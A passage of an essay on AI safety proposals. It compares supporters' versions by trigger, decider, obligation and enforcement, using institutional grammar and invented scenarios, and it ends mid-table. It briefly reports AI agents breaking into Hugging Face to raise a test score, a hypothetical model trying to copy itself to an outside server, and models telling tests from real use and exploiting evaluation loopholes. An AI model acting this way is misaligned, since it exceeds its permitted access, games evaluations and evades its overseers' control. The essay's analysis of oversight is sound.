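# Do supporters of the same AI safety proposal agree? Comparing trigger, decider, obligation and enforcement

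## What is the difference between endorsing the same proposal and agreeing on what to do?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable AI systems. The leaders of three rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, wrote in support of it the same day. Reporters Huang and Isaac wrote in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that the four "appeared to differ on what should be done about it", and Berkowitz (2026) asked in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* whether they meant the same thing by "slow".

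Proposals for making AI safer often circulate as short phrases, such as "pace the frontier" or "pause AI". The companies, politicians and researchers who endorse a phrase may each have a fuller version in mind, or no version at all. People are in *nominal agreement* when they endorse the same words or label. They are in *substantive agreement* when their versions require the same actors to take the same action in the same circumstances. A list of signatures is enough to establish nominal agreement, but to establish substantive agreement, someone has to spell out each version in enough detail to tell what it would require in a particular case.

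Four parameters define most of what a proposal would require. The *trigger* is the event or condition that activates a duty to act. The *decider* is the person or body with authority to determine whether the trigger has occurred. The *obligation* is what must happen after that finding, who must do it, and whether the duty is voluntary or legally binding. *Enforcement* is the consequence of failing to meet the obligation and who imposes it.

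### One pledge, two readings

Suppose two fictional AI companies, Alder and Birch, sign a pledge that reads, in full, "We will pause if a model becomes dangerous." The trigger and obligation are vague, and the pledge doesn't specify a decider or any enforcement. Each company fills these gaps in a way that seems natural to it.

| | Alder's reading | Birch's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model completes half of a fixed list of cyberattack tasks without help | The model, taken together with its safeguards, looks too risky |
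| Decider | A government regulator | Birch's chief executive |
| Obligation | Halt training, as the law requires | Delay the release, if the chief executive sees fit |
| Enforcement | Fines and a court order | None, beyond bad press |

A model learns from data during training, so Alder's halt stops the model from becoming more capable, whereas Birch's delay only postpones its public release. Suppose Alder operates in a country whose legislature has made Alder's reading law, and Birch in a country with no such law.

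Suppose each company is partway through training a new model, and on the same morning each model completes 55% of the tasks on the list. The regulator finds that Alder's model has crossed the line, and Alder stops the training run by evening. Birch's chief executive sees the same result, concludes that the safeguards will hold, and lets training continue, though she may delay the launch by a month. Neither company has lied, because each did what it thought it had promised. An outsider who had counted both as supporters of a pause would have been right that both signed, but wrong to expect both to stop training.

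Birch's reading is sometimes the stricter one. Suppose both models complete only 30% of the tasks, but each tries to copy itself to an outside server during testing. The fixed test gives the regulator no grounds to act, so Alder's pledge, as Alder reads it, requires nothing, and Alder may train and launch on schedule. Birch's chief executive is alarmed and holds the release. Because which version demands more can depend on the case, the two should be compared on specific cases.

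Both readings have real counterparts. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Anthropic has argued for government authority to intervene in the deployment of AI systems that present significant risks. According to the same report, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Some cases combine the two readings. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reported that the pause lasted two weeks. Pausing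 was what Alder would do, but OpenAI did it on the kind of authority Birch has in mind.

Some evidence from ordinary work meetings suggests that people may sign a proposal in good faith without noticing that they disagree about what to do. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 real work meetings with 43 participants. Language models read each transcript and wrote multiple-choice questions about what the group had settled. The participants answered separately and, where their answers differed, marked whether this reflected a disagreement nobody had voiced. Questions from the best of three models revealed an average of 2.89 such disagreements per meeting, and questions from all three revealed 87 distinct ones, or nearly five per meeting. In the paper's opening illustration, a technical lead tells an engineer to "learn Torch", meaning an old version of a programming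 library, and the engineer spends a week learning the modern one.

The study's formal definition of hidden disagreement is close to what we need for comparing policies. Let *c*ᵢ(*x*) be what person *i* would commit to on issue *x*. A hidden disagreement exists when a conversation ends in apparent agreement but *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≠ *c*ⱼ(*x*) for at least two people on at least one issue. It is unclear how far the meeting figures apply to public pledges. Colleagues in a meeting mostly want to understand each other, whereas a company with lawyers and competitors may know that its reading differs from a rival's and prefer not to mention it. The study does support the claim that hidden disagreement can arise without anyone having a motive for it.

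### What is required, and how bindingly

Obligation needs more care than the other parameters because it combines two questions. The first is content, or what the party is asked to do, such as halt training, delay a release or let inspectors in. The second is force, or whether the party may decide not to do it. People can agree completely on content and still disagree widely about force.

Amodei's own position keeps the two separate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the follow-up he published that November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation built on five principles, including testing and auditing, and outside evaluators embedded in the companies. He then listed steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily in the same direction. A rival that copied every one of those steps but lobbied against the legislation would agree with him about what to do this year, but disagree about whether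 anyone should be free to stop doing it next year. Whether to require such steps by law is an open question across the industry. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that most initiatives for managing AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

A proposal can be legally binding without any means of enforcement. A legislature can order companies to report alarming test results within ten days but provide no fine, no inspector and no right for anyone to sue. A company that misses the deadline has broken the law, but nothing further happens to it. Roman lawyers called this kind of statute *lex imperfecta*. Voluntary rules, meanwhile, can carry penalties, as when an industry association expels a member for breaking a code it chose to join. Whether a proposal should be law is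 therefore a separate question from how it should be enforced.

### The AI terms inside the parameters

Some technical terms can hide a disagreement just as "pause" does. One definition of a *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on capability relative to today's best models, on capability combined with danger to the public, and on the computing power used in training, along with the view that the term is hype. The choice of definition affects which models a rule covers. A rule for the most capable current models can stop covering a model once newer ones surpass it, while a rule for every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power covers more models each year as developers build larger ones.

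Regulators use computing power to measure the size of a training run. They count floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, while a US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations exceeded the European threshold but not the American one, although both governments used training size to pick out the models that mattered.

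Training size is also an imperfect guide to ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that early rules were based on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Since then, later training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, has become relatively more important, and so has the computing power a developer uses each time the model runs. Two models with the same pre-training figures can therefore differ considerably in ability.

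The more direct approach is to test the model. A *capability evaluation* is a systematic test of what a model can do, and a *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a model becomes subject to extra requirements. Alder's list of cyberattack tasks is an evaluation, and the 50% mark is a threshold. Such a trigger is attractive because two honest people reading the same score will reach the same finding. But the score has to be trustworthy, and Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous model might score below the threshold. Somebody who cares as much about safety as Alder does might therefore sincerely prefer Birch's reading, which leaves room for judgement.

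An obligation can apply to a model's public release or to its internal use. *Public release* means making the model available to people outside the company. *Internal use* means running it inside the company, for instance to write software or do research. This can begin well before release, or happen even if the model is never released. A duty to delay release does not restrict internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so holding back a product launch would not by itself have prevented the attack.

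The same goes for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds more capable AI, which then does the same, with less and less human involvement. A company can do all of this in private. Amodei (2026) wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that it was already starting to happen across the industry, while his November outline asked for speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement. Two people who both want a limit may place the trigger far apart, one at the start of the process and the other just before it becomes full.

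### Counting endorsements

People treat endorsements as evidence that the field has reached agreement. In July 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" on the need for third parties to test AI systems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him in a piece about AI leaders converging on regulation. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, saw a consensus forming around a slowdown in research some days before Amodei's essay appeared. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described a statement whose signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Their signatures can't all be counted as support for slowing down, because someone who expects the need never to arise could have signed in good faith.

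Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mapped the ethics guidelines that companies, research institutions and public bodies had issued over the previous five years. They found that the documents converged on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but differed substantively over what the principles meant, why they mattered, which actors they applied to and how to implement them. Counting the many guidelines that favoured transparency would therefore have revealed little about who had to disclose what.

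The number of people who sign a proposal doesn't show how many agree on all of it, even when most agree on each part. Suppose 80 of 100 signatories share the same reading of the trigger, 80 share the same reading of the decider, and likewise for obligation and enforcement. The number who share all four readings could be as high as 80, if the same 20 people dissent every time, or as low as 20, if a different 20 dissent each time. If the four readings vary independently, it is about 41, since 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. Real readings are probably related, because someone who wants a regulator to decide will tend to want a law behind the regulator, so the upper part of the range seems more likely.

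Endorsements still have some value as evidence, because endorsers sometimes say enough to establish that they agree on a particular point. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Altman was equally clear that it does not mean stopping. Their versions match on that part of the obligation. Finding out whether the rest matches requires checking each parameter separately.

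The four-parameter test combines older tools and has no known inventor. Political scientists have long used a scheme called the grammar of institutions to split rules into their parts. Writers on AI policy already speak of *if-then commitments*, which Bengio and colleagues define as agreements, frameworks or regulations that specify what to do when certain predefined conditions are met. The "if" is a trigger and the "then" is an obligation. Alder and Birch could write identical if-then commitments and still disagree about what to do on Tuesday, because the formula doesn't require them to specify who decides whether the "if" has come true, or what happens to a company that ignores the "then".

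## Which older methods break a rule into such parts?

The four-parameter test most closely resembles a scheme that political scientists devised to compare rules across settings as different as legislatures and irrigation systems. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) sorts the shared statements that guide a group's behaviour into rules, norms and shared strategies, according to which components each statement contains.

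### The five components

Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, revised the grammar and illustrated it with everyday cases. In one of them, villagers must not let livestock trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner pays a fine. A full statement has five components:

- The *attributes* pick out the people or organisations that the statement covers, here the villagers.
- The *deontic* is the verb that turns the statement into an order, a ban or a permission: "must", "must not" or "may".
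- The *aim* is the action or outcome that the deontic governs, here the trampling of the channels.
- The *conditions* fix when and where the statement applies.
- The *or else* is the penalty for breaking it, here the fine.

The village rule has no stated condition, and the grammar's default is that such a statement applies at all times and in all places it covers. Likewise, a statement with no attributes applies to every member of the group. These defaults work well in a village where everyone knows the customs, but they are risky for public pledges. If a company promises to admit inspectors and gives no dates, its lawyers may not accept "at all times" as a fair reading. The four-parameter test would instead record the trigger as unstated.

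A statement with all five components is a *rule*. Removing the fine turns the village rule into a *norm*, because villagers still have a duty but face no agreed penalty for neglecting it. Ostrom's example of a norm is the instruction, posted on a shared microwave, for users to clean up their mess. Removing the deontic as well turns the statement into a *shared strategy*, which people follow because they expect others to do the same. For example, when a phone call drops, the person who placed it calls back.

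Alder and Birch's pledge, "We will pause if a model becomes dangerous", has no "or else", so it can't be a rule in this sense. It is a norm if "will" expresses a promise, or a shared strategy if "will" is just a forecast.

The three deontics can be defined in terms of one another, which helps show when proposals with different wording agree. Let O(*a*) mean that someone must do *a*, F(*a*) that they must not, and P(*a*) that they may. Then F(*a*) = O(not *a*), and P(*a*) = not F(*a*). For example, a senator who would forbid companies to release untested models wants the same thing as one who would require companies to withhold them.

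Ostrom set three strict requirements for an "or else". The group must have chosen the penalty collectively. Another rule or norm must change what somebody is allowed or required to do after a violation. For example, taking a neighbour's goat is normally theft, so the village must permit or require it once the goat has been in the channel. Finally, somebody must have the job of watching for violations. Private and self-organised groups can meet these requirements, so the penalty need not come from a government. But writing "or else" on a sign doesn't make a rule if nobody has authority to check for violations or punish them.

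### Slogan words

Ostrom wanted this much detail because she thought policy advisers left it out. She complained that people used "slogan words" such as "privatization" and "decentralization" in place of careful analysis, without specifying which rules they would change. Her most dramatic example is the advice Western scholars gave Russia and its neighbours after the Soviet Union collapsed. Governments tried to carry out many of the proposals for a market economy, and the results included monopolies, massive corruption and little growth. That outcome surely had many causes, and it is hard to know how much a more exact vocabulary would have helped.

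In what Ostrom calls the Snatch Game, one trader can grab the other's goods instead of exchanging something for them. She found that introducing even an elementary property right required changes to seven rules. Someone has to settle, for instance, who counts as an owner, how people become owners and what owners may do. Two advisers could both recommend private property and still disagree about all of these questions.

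She also borrowed the idea of a "babbling equilibrium" from the theory of signalling. People are in one when those who send a signal and those who receive it attach different meanings to it. Ostrom thought social scientists were in one over the word "norm", which some used for statements with penalties and others for statements without.

### One rule, parsed in full

The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2022) revises the grammar for people who code whole policy documents. It has a separate component for the *object*, the person or thing that receives the action, and it divides conditions into two kinds. An *activation condition* is the event or setting that brings a statement into force, which is very close to what we call a trigger. An *execution constraint* limits how, when or where the actor carries out the action.

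Teaching material for the revised grammar includes a rule that organic farmers, once certified, must send an agency an organic systems plan every year, or else the agency may suspend their certification. Treating the penalty as a separate statement gives two columns.

| Component | Duty on the farmers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Organic farmers | The agency |
| Deontic | Must | May |
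| Aim | Submit | Suspend |
| Direct object | An organic systems plan | Farming certification |
| Indirect object | The agency | None |
| Activation condition | Once certified | A farmer has not submitted the plan (implied) |
| Execution constraint | Annually | None stated |
| Or else | The agency may suspend certification | None stated |

The word "may", written P(suspend), means only that the rule does not forbid suspension. The agency complies with this rule whether it suspends every late farmer, none of them, or only those it dislikes. It also chooses how long a suspension lasts and what a farmer must do to end it. If the word were "must", the agency would have to suspend every late farmer, but it would still choose the length.

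Some supporters of the farming rule could therefore expect automatic suspension, and others only a warning letter. By contrast, a rule parsed in *The Institutional Grammar* (Siddiki, Brady and Frantz, 2023) requires owners of existing wastewater plants to file an operations and maintenance plan within a year, or else the responsible department "will suspend" the plant's licence. A plant owner who misses the deadline should expect suspension, while an organic farmer can reasonably hope for leniency. Both statements could still count as rules under Ostrom's definition, because the backing for an "or else" may either permit or require the penalty.

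One penalty can be backed by another. In a longer example from Frantz and Siddiki, organic farmers must follow the regulations and accept regular reviews. If they don't, certifiers must suspend or revoke their certification, and if a certifier fails to do so, the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation. The department can choose not to act, and the example includes no penalty for it. Any such chain has to end, so the last enforcer in it faces no further penalty.

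### Where the decider goes

If a farmer sends the agency a single page reading "same as last year", we can't tell from the parse whether she has submitted an organic systems plan, and the table has no empty cell to show that anything is missing. The grammar has components for who must act and when, but none for who determines that the time has come. If-then commitments have the same gap.

| Parameter | Where the grammar puts it |
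|---|---|
| Trigger | Conditions, especially activation conditions |
| Decider | No component of its own |
| Obligation | Attributes, deontic, aim, object and execution constraints |
| Enforcement | Or else, together with the statement behind it |

Frantz and Siddiki allow a condition to be a whole statement with its own actor, and this second statement sometimes identifies the decider. They mention an official who may sanction someone if the official believes that this person has committed a violation. The official's belief activates the power to punish even if it is mistaken, so the official is the decider. In this form, Alder's reading of the pledge becomes "Alder must halt training if the regulator finds that the model has completed half the tasks", and Birch's becomes "Birch may delay the release if its chief executive believes that the model is too risky".

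In other cases the decider appears in a different part of the rulebook. Ostrom sorts rules into seven types by which part of a situation they directly affect. Two are especially useful here. *Position rules* create posts, such as judge or inspector. *Aggregation rules* settle "who is to decide" when several people share control of a decision, and how much weight each has.

The rule for combining experts' judgments can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose a panel of three must decide whether a model is dangerous, and each member independently has a 50% chance of concluding that it is. The panel finds danger 12.5% of the time if all three must agree (0.5³ = 0.125), 50% if a majority is enough, and 87.5% if one member is enough. Real experts looking at the same evidence would not be independent, which would bring these figures closer together. Still, two people who both want "an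 expert panel" to decide may support very different rules.

An aggregation rule also needs a default for when the members can't agree. Ostrom cites a laboratory study of groups that had to decide unanimously, in which the economist Charles Plott and two colleagues reported that the default "literally determines the outcomes" of such processes. Two panels with the same members and the same evidence could therefore reach opposite results if one lets training continue unless its members agree to stop it, and the other stops training unless its members agree to continue.

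### Obligation, precision and delegation

The grammar also does little to distinguish degrees of legal force. "Must" is the same deontic in a golf club's rules as in a statute, although a member can escape the club's rules by resigning. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) treats legal force as a separate dimension, rating agreements between states on obligation, precision and delegation.

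In *The Concept of Legalization*, *obligation* means that rules or commitments legally bind the states. This is narrower than the obligation parameter used here, which also covers what the parties must do and includes voluntary duties. *Precision* means that the rules define unambiguously what conduct they require, authorise or ban. *Delegation* means that the states have granted authority to third parties, for instance to interpret the rules and settle disputes. Each dimension is a matter of degree, but even splitting each into high and low gives eight kinds of agreement. For example, a treaty can bind its members in precise terms and still leave each of them to judge its own compliance.

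The delegation scale is the most useful part of the scheme for thinking about deciders. Researchers graded delegation as low where an international body only consults and helps member states bargain, and as moderate where it gathers substantial information, monitors members or offers non-binding arbitration. They graded it as high only where the body has strong powers to judge disputes or independent administrative power.

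Placing a proposal on this scale requires knowing both who the decider is and whether the decider's finding binds anyone. Two proposals might name the same outside laboratory to test AI models. If the laboratory's report goes to a chief executive who may ignore it, the chief executive is the real decider and delegation is moderate at best. The laboratory is the real decider if its report automatically halts the release. Birch's reading of the pledge involves no delegation, since its chief executive is not a third party.

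*The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precision and delegation can move in opposite directions. Precision makes an agreement more legalised, but it may indicate that states have delegated less. Alder's regulator, for example, has a fixed list of tasks and a 50% mark, so it has little to do except read the score. A regulator told to stop "dangerous" models would have a much vaguer mandate and much more power. So two supporters of regulation who disagree about how precise a law should be may really disagree about how far to trust the regulator.

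The scheme can't replace the grammar, because it has no separate score for what triggers a duty or what happens to a state that ignores it.

### Does a penalty make the difference between a rule and a norm?

*The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a critique with almost the same title as the original article, disputes the distinction that Crawford and Ostrom drew. It argues that, except for routine behaviour, we can always assume disobedience has some consequence. Someone who ignores the microwave sign may feel guilty or get a cold look from a colleague. People who obey a rule with a formal penalty, meanwhile, often don't know what the penalty is and act out of feelings such as shame. The paper proposes grading sanctions by seriousness, from automatic and emotional reactions up to tangible sanctions such as fines.

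The grammar already has a way to represent such feelings. Ostrom adds "delta parameters" to a person's payoffs, one for obeying (δᵒ) and one for breaking a prescription (δᵇ). Each covers both inner feelings, such as pride or guilt, and effects from outside, such as a change in reputation. In a simplified version, treat δᵒ as the size of the reward for obeying and δᵇ as the size of the cost of breaking the rule. Let *g* be the gain from breaking it, *f* the fine and *p* the chance of having to pay. A person who weighs all of these equally will obey if

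δᵒ + δᵇ + *pf* ≥ *g*.

Suppose a company would save $10 million by skipping a safety test, but would then face a one-in-four chance of a $20 million fine. The expected fine is $5 million. The company will run the test only if its reputation and its managers' consciences are together worth at least another $5 million to it.

Shame and fines are interchangeable in this sum, which supports the critics' idea of a continuous scale. But the sum leaves out that imposing a fine takes authority, whereas anyone can disapprove. That seems a good reason to keep the distinction, at least when the question is who has power over whom.

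A comparison of proposals can mostly avoid this dispute by recording what the consequence is and who imposes it. For example, Birch's only penalty was bad press, which is a mild sanction on the critics' scale but not an "or else" by Ostrom's tests. Recording it as "bad press, from journalists" is more informative than using either label.

### How reliably can people code a law?

Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues (2010), in *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Analysis*, made the first attempt to code legislation with the grammar. They coded a 2005 abortion law from the state of Georgia and part of a US federal transport law, which governs the regional bodies that plan transport projects. They relaxed Ostrom's tests by counting any explicit penalty as an "or else". Even so, only 4 of the 117 statements in the Georgia law were rules, while 110 were norms and 3 were strategies. All 128 statements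 in the transport law were norms.

Planning bodies that ignored the transport law could lose federal funding, but the coders had decided to count only penalties stated in the text. Basurto and colleagues acknowledge that all the statements would probably have been rules if they had read the laws as part of the wider legal system. When a document has no "or else", an analyst should look for one elsewhere before recording that there is no enforcement.

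To check reliability, two coders coded sample sections of each law. They revised their guidelines after a first round and then did a second, aiming for agreement above 80%. These are the second-round results, sorted by agreement on the transport law, from highest to lowest.

| What the coders had to identify | US transport law | Georgia abortion law |
|---|---|---|
| Or else | 100% | 100% |
| Aims | 90% | 94% |
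| Deontics | 85% | 94% |
| Separate statements | 71% | 90% |
| Attributes | 70% | 94% |
| Conditions | 45% | 88% |

The perfect scores for "or else" are less impressive than they look because the transport law contained no explicit penalties, and coders can easily agree that nothing is there. Attributes scored low in that law partly because passive sentences hid the actor and partly because organisations had overlapping roles. Someone coding an AI pledge that "models will be tested" would have the same difficulty working out who must test them.

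The 45% for conditions is more worrying, because conditions contain the trigger. But some of that disagreement was probably about labels. Basurto and colleagues give the example of planning bodies that must coordinate plans crossing two regions. One coder might treat the crossing as a condition of the duty and another as a description of the plans, but both could still agree on what a planning body must do in a given case. A test that compares what each version requires in particular cases should therefore be somewhat more reliable than these figures suggest, though nobody seems to have measured this.

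Even specialists can be inconsistent about conditions. Siddiki and colleagues discuss a wastewater rule that exempts any plant that "has been granted an exception". They list that clause as an activation condition, but mark it as an execution constraint when they annotate the same sentence. Neither label identifies who grants the exceptions, which a plant owner would want to know.

One response is to use fewer, broader categories. In *Governance in Practice*, Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026) studied how open-source software projects define their members' roles. They searched 8,000 projects on GitHub and found 54 governance files with content to analyse. They recorded each role's scope, privileges and responsibilities, and how people gain or lose it, rather than parsing every clause. If a file didn't mention one of these, they wrote "absent" rather than guess.

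This was enough to reveal what Oliveira and colleagues call "role drift", in which identical titles carry different responsibilities and different titles describe similar work. In the marimo project, for instance, maintainers have final authority over the project's direction, while in Vitess they are accountable through peer review and votes. But the simplification leaves out most of the "or else", because losing a role is the only sanction that fits under the four headings.

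Using broader categories still required judgment. Oliveira and colleagues first tried to group similar roles with clustering software, but the groups changed whenever they adjusted the settings, partly because a single maintainer often did jobs that other projects divided among several people. Three of the researchers then went through the roles together and accepted only unanimous decisions. This is a sensible way to reach a careful answer, but it doesn't show how often they would have agreed working alone.

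## How is a proposal decomposed and compared, step by step?

To find out whether two supporters of a proposal agree, an analyst doesn't have to parse every clause they have published. It is usually enough to learn what each says about the four parameters and then put the same cases to both. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the parties and the date.
2. Collect each party's own words.
3. Fill the four parameters with quotations.
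4. Mark whatever a party has left unstated.
5. Compare the versions parameter by parameter.
6. Run *scenario tests*, which put one described case to each version and compare what each requires.
7. Ask each party which change would make it withdraw its support.

In an invented example, a campaign group called Cedar and an association of AI companies called Dogwood both endorse the slogan "Take dangerous models offline". Taking a model offline means withdrawing it from the people who use it.

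### Who said what, and when

A company, its chief executive and its trade association may each take a different position on the same bill, so it is a mistake for an analyst to list "the industry" as a party. A statement from a trade association such as Dogwood is good evidence of the association's own position but only weak evidence of any one member's.

The analyst should then record every position as it stood on the same date. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of nineteen countries and the European Union, and left out anything published after 30 July 2026. Without a common date, comparing Cedar's 2024 leaflet with Dogwood's 2026 code might show a disagreement over a position that Cedar had since dropped.

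Collecting each party's words is difficult because parties say many things, some of which conflict. The European University Institute has dealt with this problem for political parties. It runs a voting advice application, a website where voters respond to a few dozen policy statements and see which parties are closest to their views. For the 2024 European elections, experts in each of the 27 member states looked for a party's position in seven types of source, in a fixed order. The party's current European manifesto came first, while interviews, press releases and social media posts came fourth. The institute also invited the parties to fill in the questionnaire themselves. Where a party's answers differed from the experts' answers, the institute asked the party for more evidence, and the country's experts made the final decision.

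A similar order for AI proposals might begin with bills and signed commitments, followed by official policy papers, testimony and speeches, and finally interviews and posts. Schwab and colleagues were stricter and did not rely on summaries, commentary or news reports. That works for laws because governments publish them. But a chief executive's view of a pause may be recorded only in a newspaper, and it seems better to include her remark, labelled as reported speech, than to leave it out.

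### Filling in the parameters

Each party's version can be written as

*P* = (*T*, *D*, *O*, *E*),

where *T* is the trigger, *D* the decider, *O* the obligation and *E* the enforcement. Each slot should hold a quotation. A paraphrase gives the analyst's own assumptions an easy way in, since somebody who expects a "pause" to mean a halt in training will tend to write "halt training". Schwab and colleagues copied out each legal provision word for word, and recorded that it addressed a given risk only if they could point to the passage that did so. They never inferred the risk from the industry a law covered. The equivalent here is to write "unstated" in any slot for which there is no quotation.

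Here are the two invented versions. Obligation has one row for content and one for force.

| Parameter | Cedar | Dogwood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "A model injures someone, or nearly does" | "A model injures someone, or costs its users more than $1 million" | Conflicting |
| Decider | "The national regulator" | "The developer" | Conflicting |
| Obligation: content | "Take the model offline and publish a report" | "Publish a report, and take the model offline if the harm is still going on" | Dogwood's contained in Cedar's |
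| Obligation: force | "A legal duty" | "A voluntary code" | Conflicting |
| Enforcement | "A fine for each day of delay" | Unstated | Unstated |

An analyst who leaves Dogwood's enforcement slot empty should note how thorough the search was. Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had checked every class of source for a jurisdiction and an outside expert had seen the results and identified nothing further. If they couldn't finish the search, they wrote "coverage uncertain". An analyst who has read only Dogwood's press release should also write "coverage uncertain". If Dogwood had written "there should be no penalties", the slot would be filled, because that is a position on enforcement, and it would conflict with Cedar's.

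### The four verdicts

For each parameter, the comparison ends in one of four verdicts.

- **Same**: the two versions give the same answer in every case, whatever words they use.
- **One contained in the other**: one version asks for everything the other asks for, and more. A trigger that covers injuries lies inside one that covers injuries and near misses.
- **Conflicting**: both parties have given an answer, but the answers differ and neither contains the other.
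- **Unstated**: at least one party has given no answer.

"Conflicting" is broader here than in logic. A developer could satisfy both Cedar and Dogwood by acting on injuries, near misses and large losses, so their triggers don't contradict each other. Their triggers still count as conflicting because each party wants action in cases where the other wants none.

Containment often matters most in practice. If every case that triggered Dogwood's duty also triggered Cedar's, the two could vote together for Dogwood's narrower law, and Cedar could keep campaigning to cover the remaining cases. The verdict should therefore record which version is broader. For deciders, containment usually means one party is more specific, as when one asks for "an independent body" and the other names a particular institute.

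### Why silence isn't agreement

An unstated parameter does not count as a match. If it did, a party that had said only "we support safety" would match everyone on all four parameters, and the vaguest supporter would look like the centre of a consensus. Parties could also appear to agree more by deleting details from their statements.

Counting silence as disagreement would be no better, since Dogwood may turn out to support fines. The European University Institute faces a similar choice when a voter picks "no opinion" on a statement. According to its account of the scoring, the tool drops the statement from the calculation instead of treating the answer as neutral. That is fair to the voter, but under the same rule a party that has stated only one parameter, and happens to match on it, scores 100%. The number of parameters both parties have stated, which is three of the four for Cedar and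 Dogwood, should therefore always appear next to the verdicts.

### Why the trigger and the finding are different things

During the Second World War, a British regulation let the Home Secretary detain anyone he had "reasonable cause" to believe had hostile associations. He detained Robert Liversidge without giving a reason. In 1941 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, had to decide whether judges could check that reasonable cause existed. The majority accepted the minister's word that he believed he had reasonable cause. Lord Atkin dissented, arguing that "if a man has" could not mean "if a man thinks he has". English courts later adopted his view.

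Nobody in that case disputed the words of the regulation. Atkin thought the trigger was a fact that a court could look into, whereas on the majority's reading the minister's belief was enough. The same gap can open under any AI rule. Let *t*(*s*) be 1 if the trigger really has occurred in scenario *s*, and let *d*(*s*) be 1 if the decider finds that it has. In practice the duty follows *d*, so there are four possibilities:

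| | Decider finds the trigger (*d* = 1) | Decider doesn't (*d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger has occurred (*t* = 1) | Action, as intended | Missed case, no action |
| Trigger hasn't occurred (*t* = 0) | False alarm, action anyway | No action, as intended |

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to mix two cleaning products and the fumes put him in hospital. The developer says the user misread the instructions and finds that the model did not cause the injury. A regulator might well find that it did. Cedar and Dogwood would therefore lead to different outcomes here, even if both had copied the word "injures" from the same document. An analyst who records only "trigger: injury" for both proposals will miss this difference.

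It helps to run important scenarios twice, once with a decider who gets the facts right and once with one who is slow, mistaken or reluctant. Supporters of a regulator tend to picture a reluctant company, while supporters of self-regulation tend to picture a mistaken regulator, and both may be right.

### Writing the scenarios

Comparative lawyers have used tests of this kind for decades. In the 1960s Rudolf Schlesinger developed the method of asking lawyers from different countries how their own legal systems would resolve the same hypothetical problems. Mattei and Bussani (1995), in *The Trento Common Core Project*, set out a larger version for European contract, tort and property law. They wanted to avoid treating two countries' law as the same when the rules were worded identically but the courts applied them differently.

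Their most useful instruction is that if a circumstance affects the law in any one country, the questionnaire must raise it for all of them, even where it seems to make no difference. Every scenario for Cedar and Dogwood should therefore say how much money the users lost, although Cedar has never mentioned money. Otherwise the list will consist of cases that one side finds natural and will rarely test the other side's trigger.

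Contributors to the Trento project also reported the result of each case separately from the reasons lawyers gave for it. Scenario tests should do the same. Cedar and Dogwood may both want a model offline, one to protect the public and the other to protect its members from lawsuits. They agree in this case, but their reasons suggest which cases they will disagree on, such as one where the injured person has signed a waiver.

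Easy cases reveal few differences, because most versions of most proposals agree about them. To get harder cases, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, gave a language model two policies at a time and asked it for realistic cases that would comply with one and violate the other. A person can do this by hand by going down the table above and writing one case for each difference. The near miss and the million-dollar loss, for example, come from the trigger row.

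For every case, Dong and colleagues also asked separately whether the policy permitted it and whether the policy prohibited it. Both answers can be no, even though in theory one settles the other. For example, the school rule "students cannot use AI for their homework" doesn't prohibit a student from using AI to quiz herself on the course, but it doesn't clearly permit this either. An analyst comparing AI proposals can likewise ask whether a version requires the act and whether it leaves the party free not to act. If both answers are no, the version doesn't address the case, which can happen even when every slot in the table is full.

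### Counting the results

Suppose the analyst writes 20 scenarios for Cedar and Dogwood. The example is invented, and it assumes that both deciders always get the facts right.

| Scenarios | Number | Cedar requires | Dogwood requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, harm still going on | 3 | Offline and report | Offline and report |
| Injury, harm over | 3 | Offline and report | Report |
| Near miss | 6 | Offline and report | Nothing |
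| Loss above $1 million, nobody hurt, harm over | 2 | Nothing | Report |
| None of these | 6 | Nothing | Nothing |

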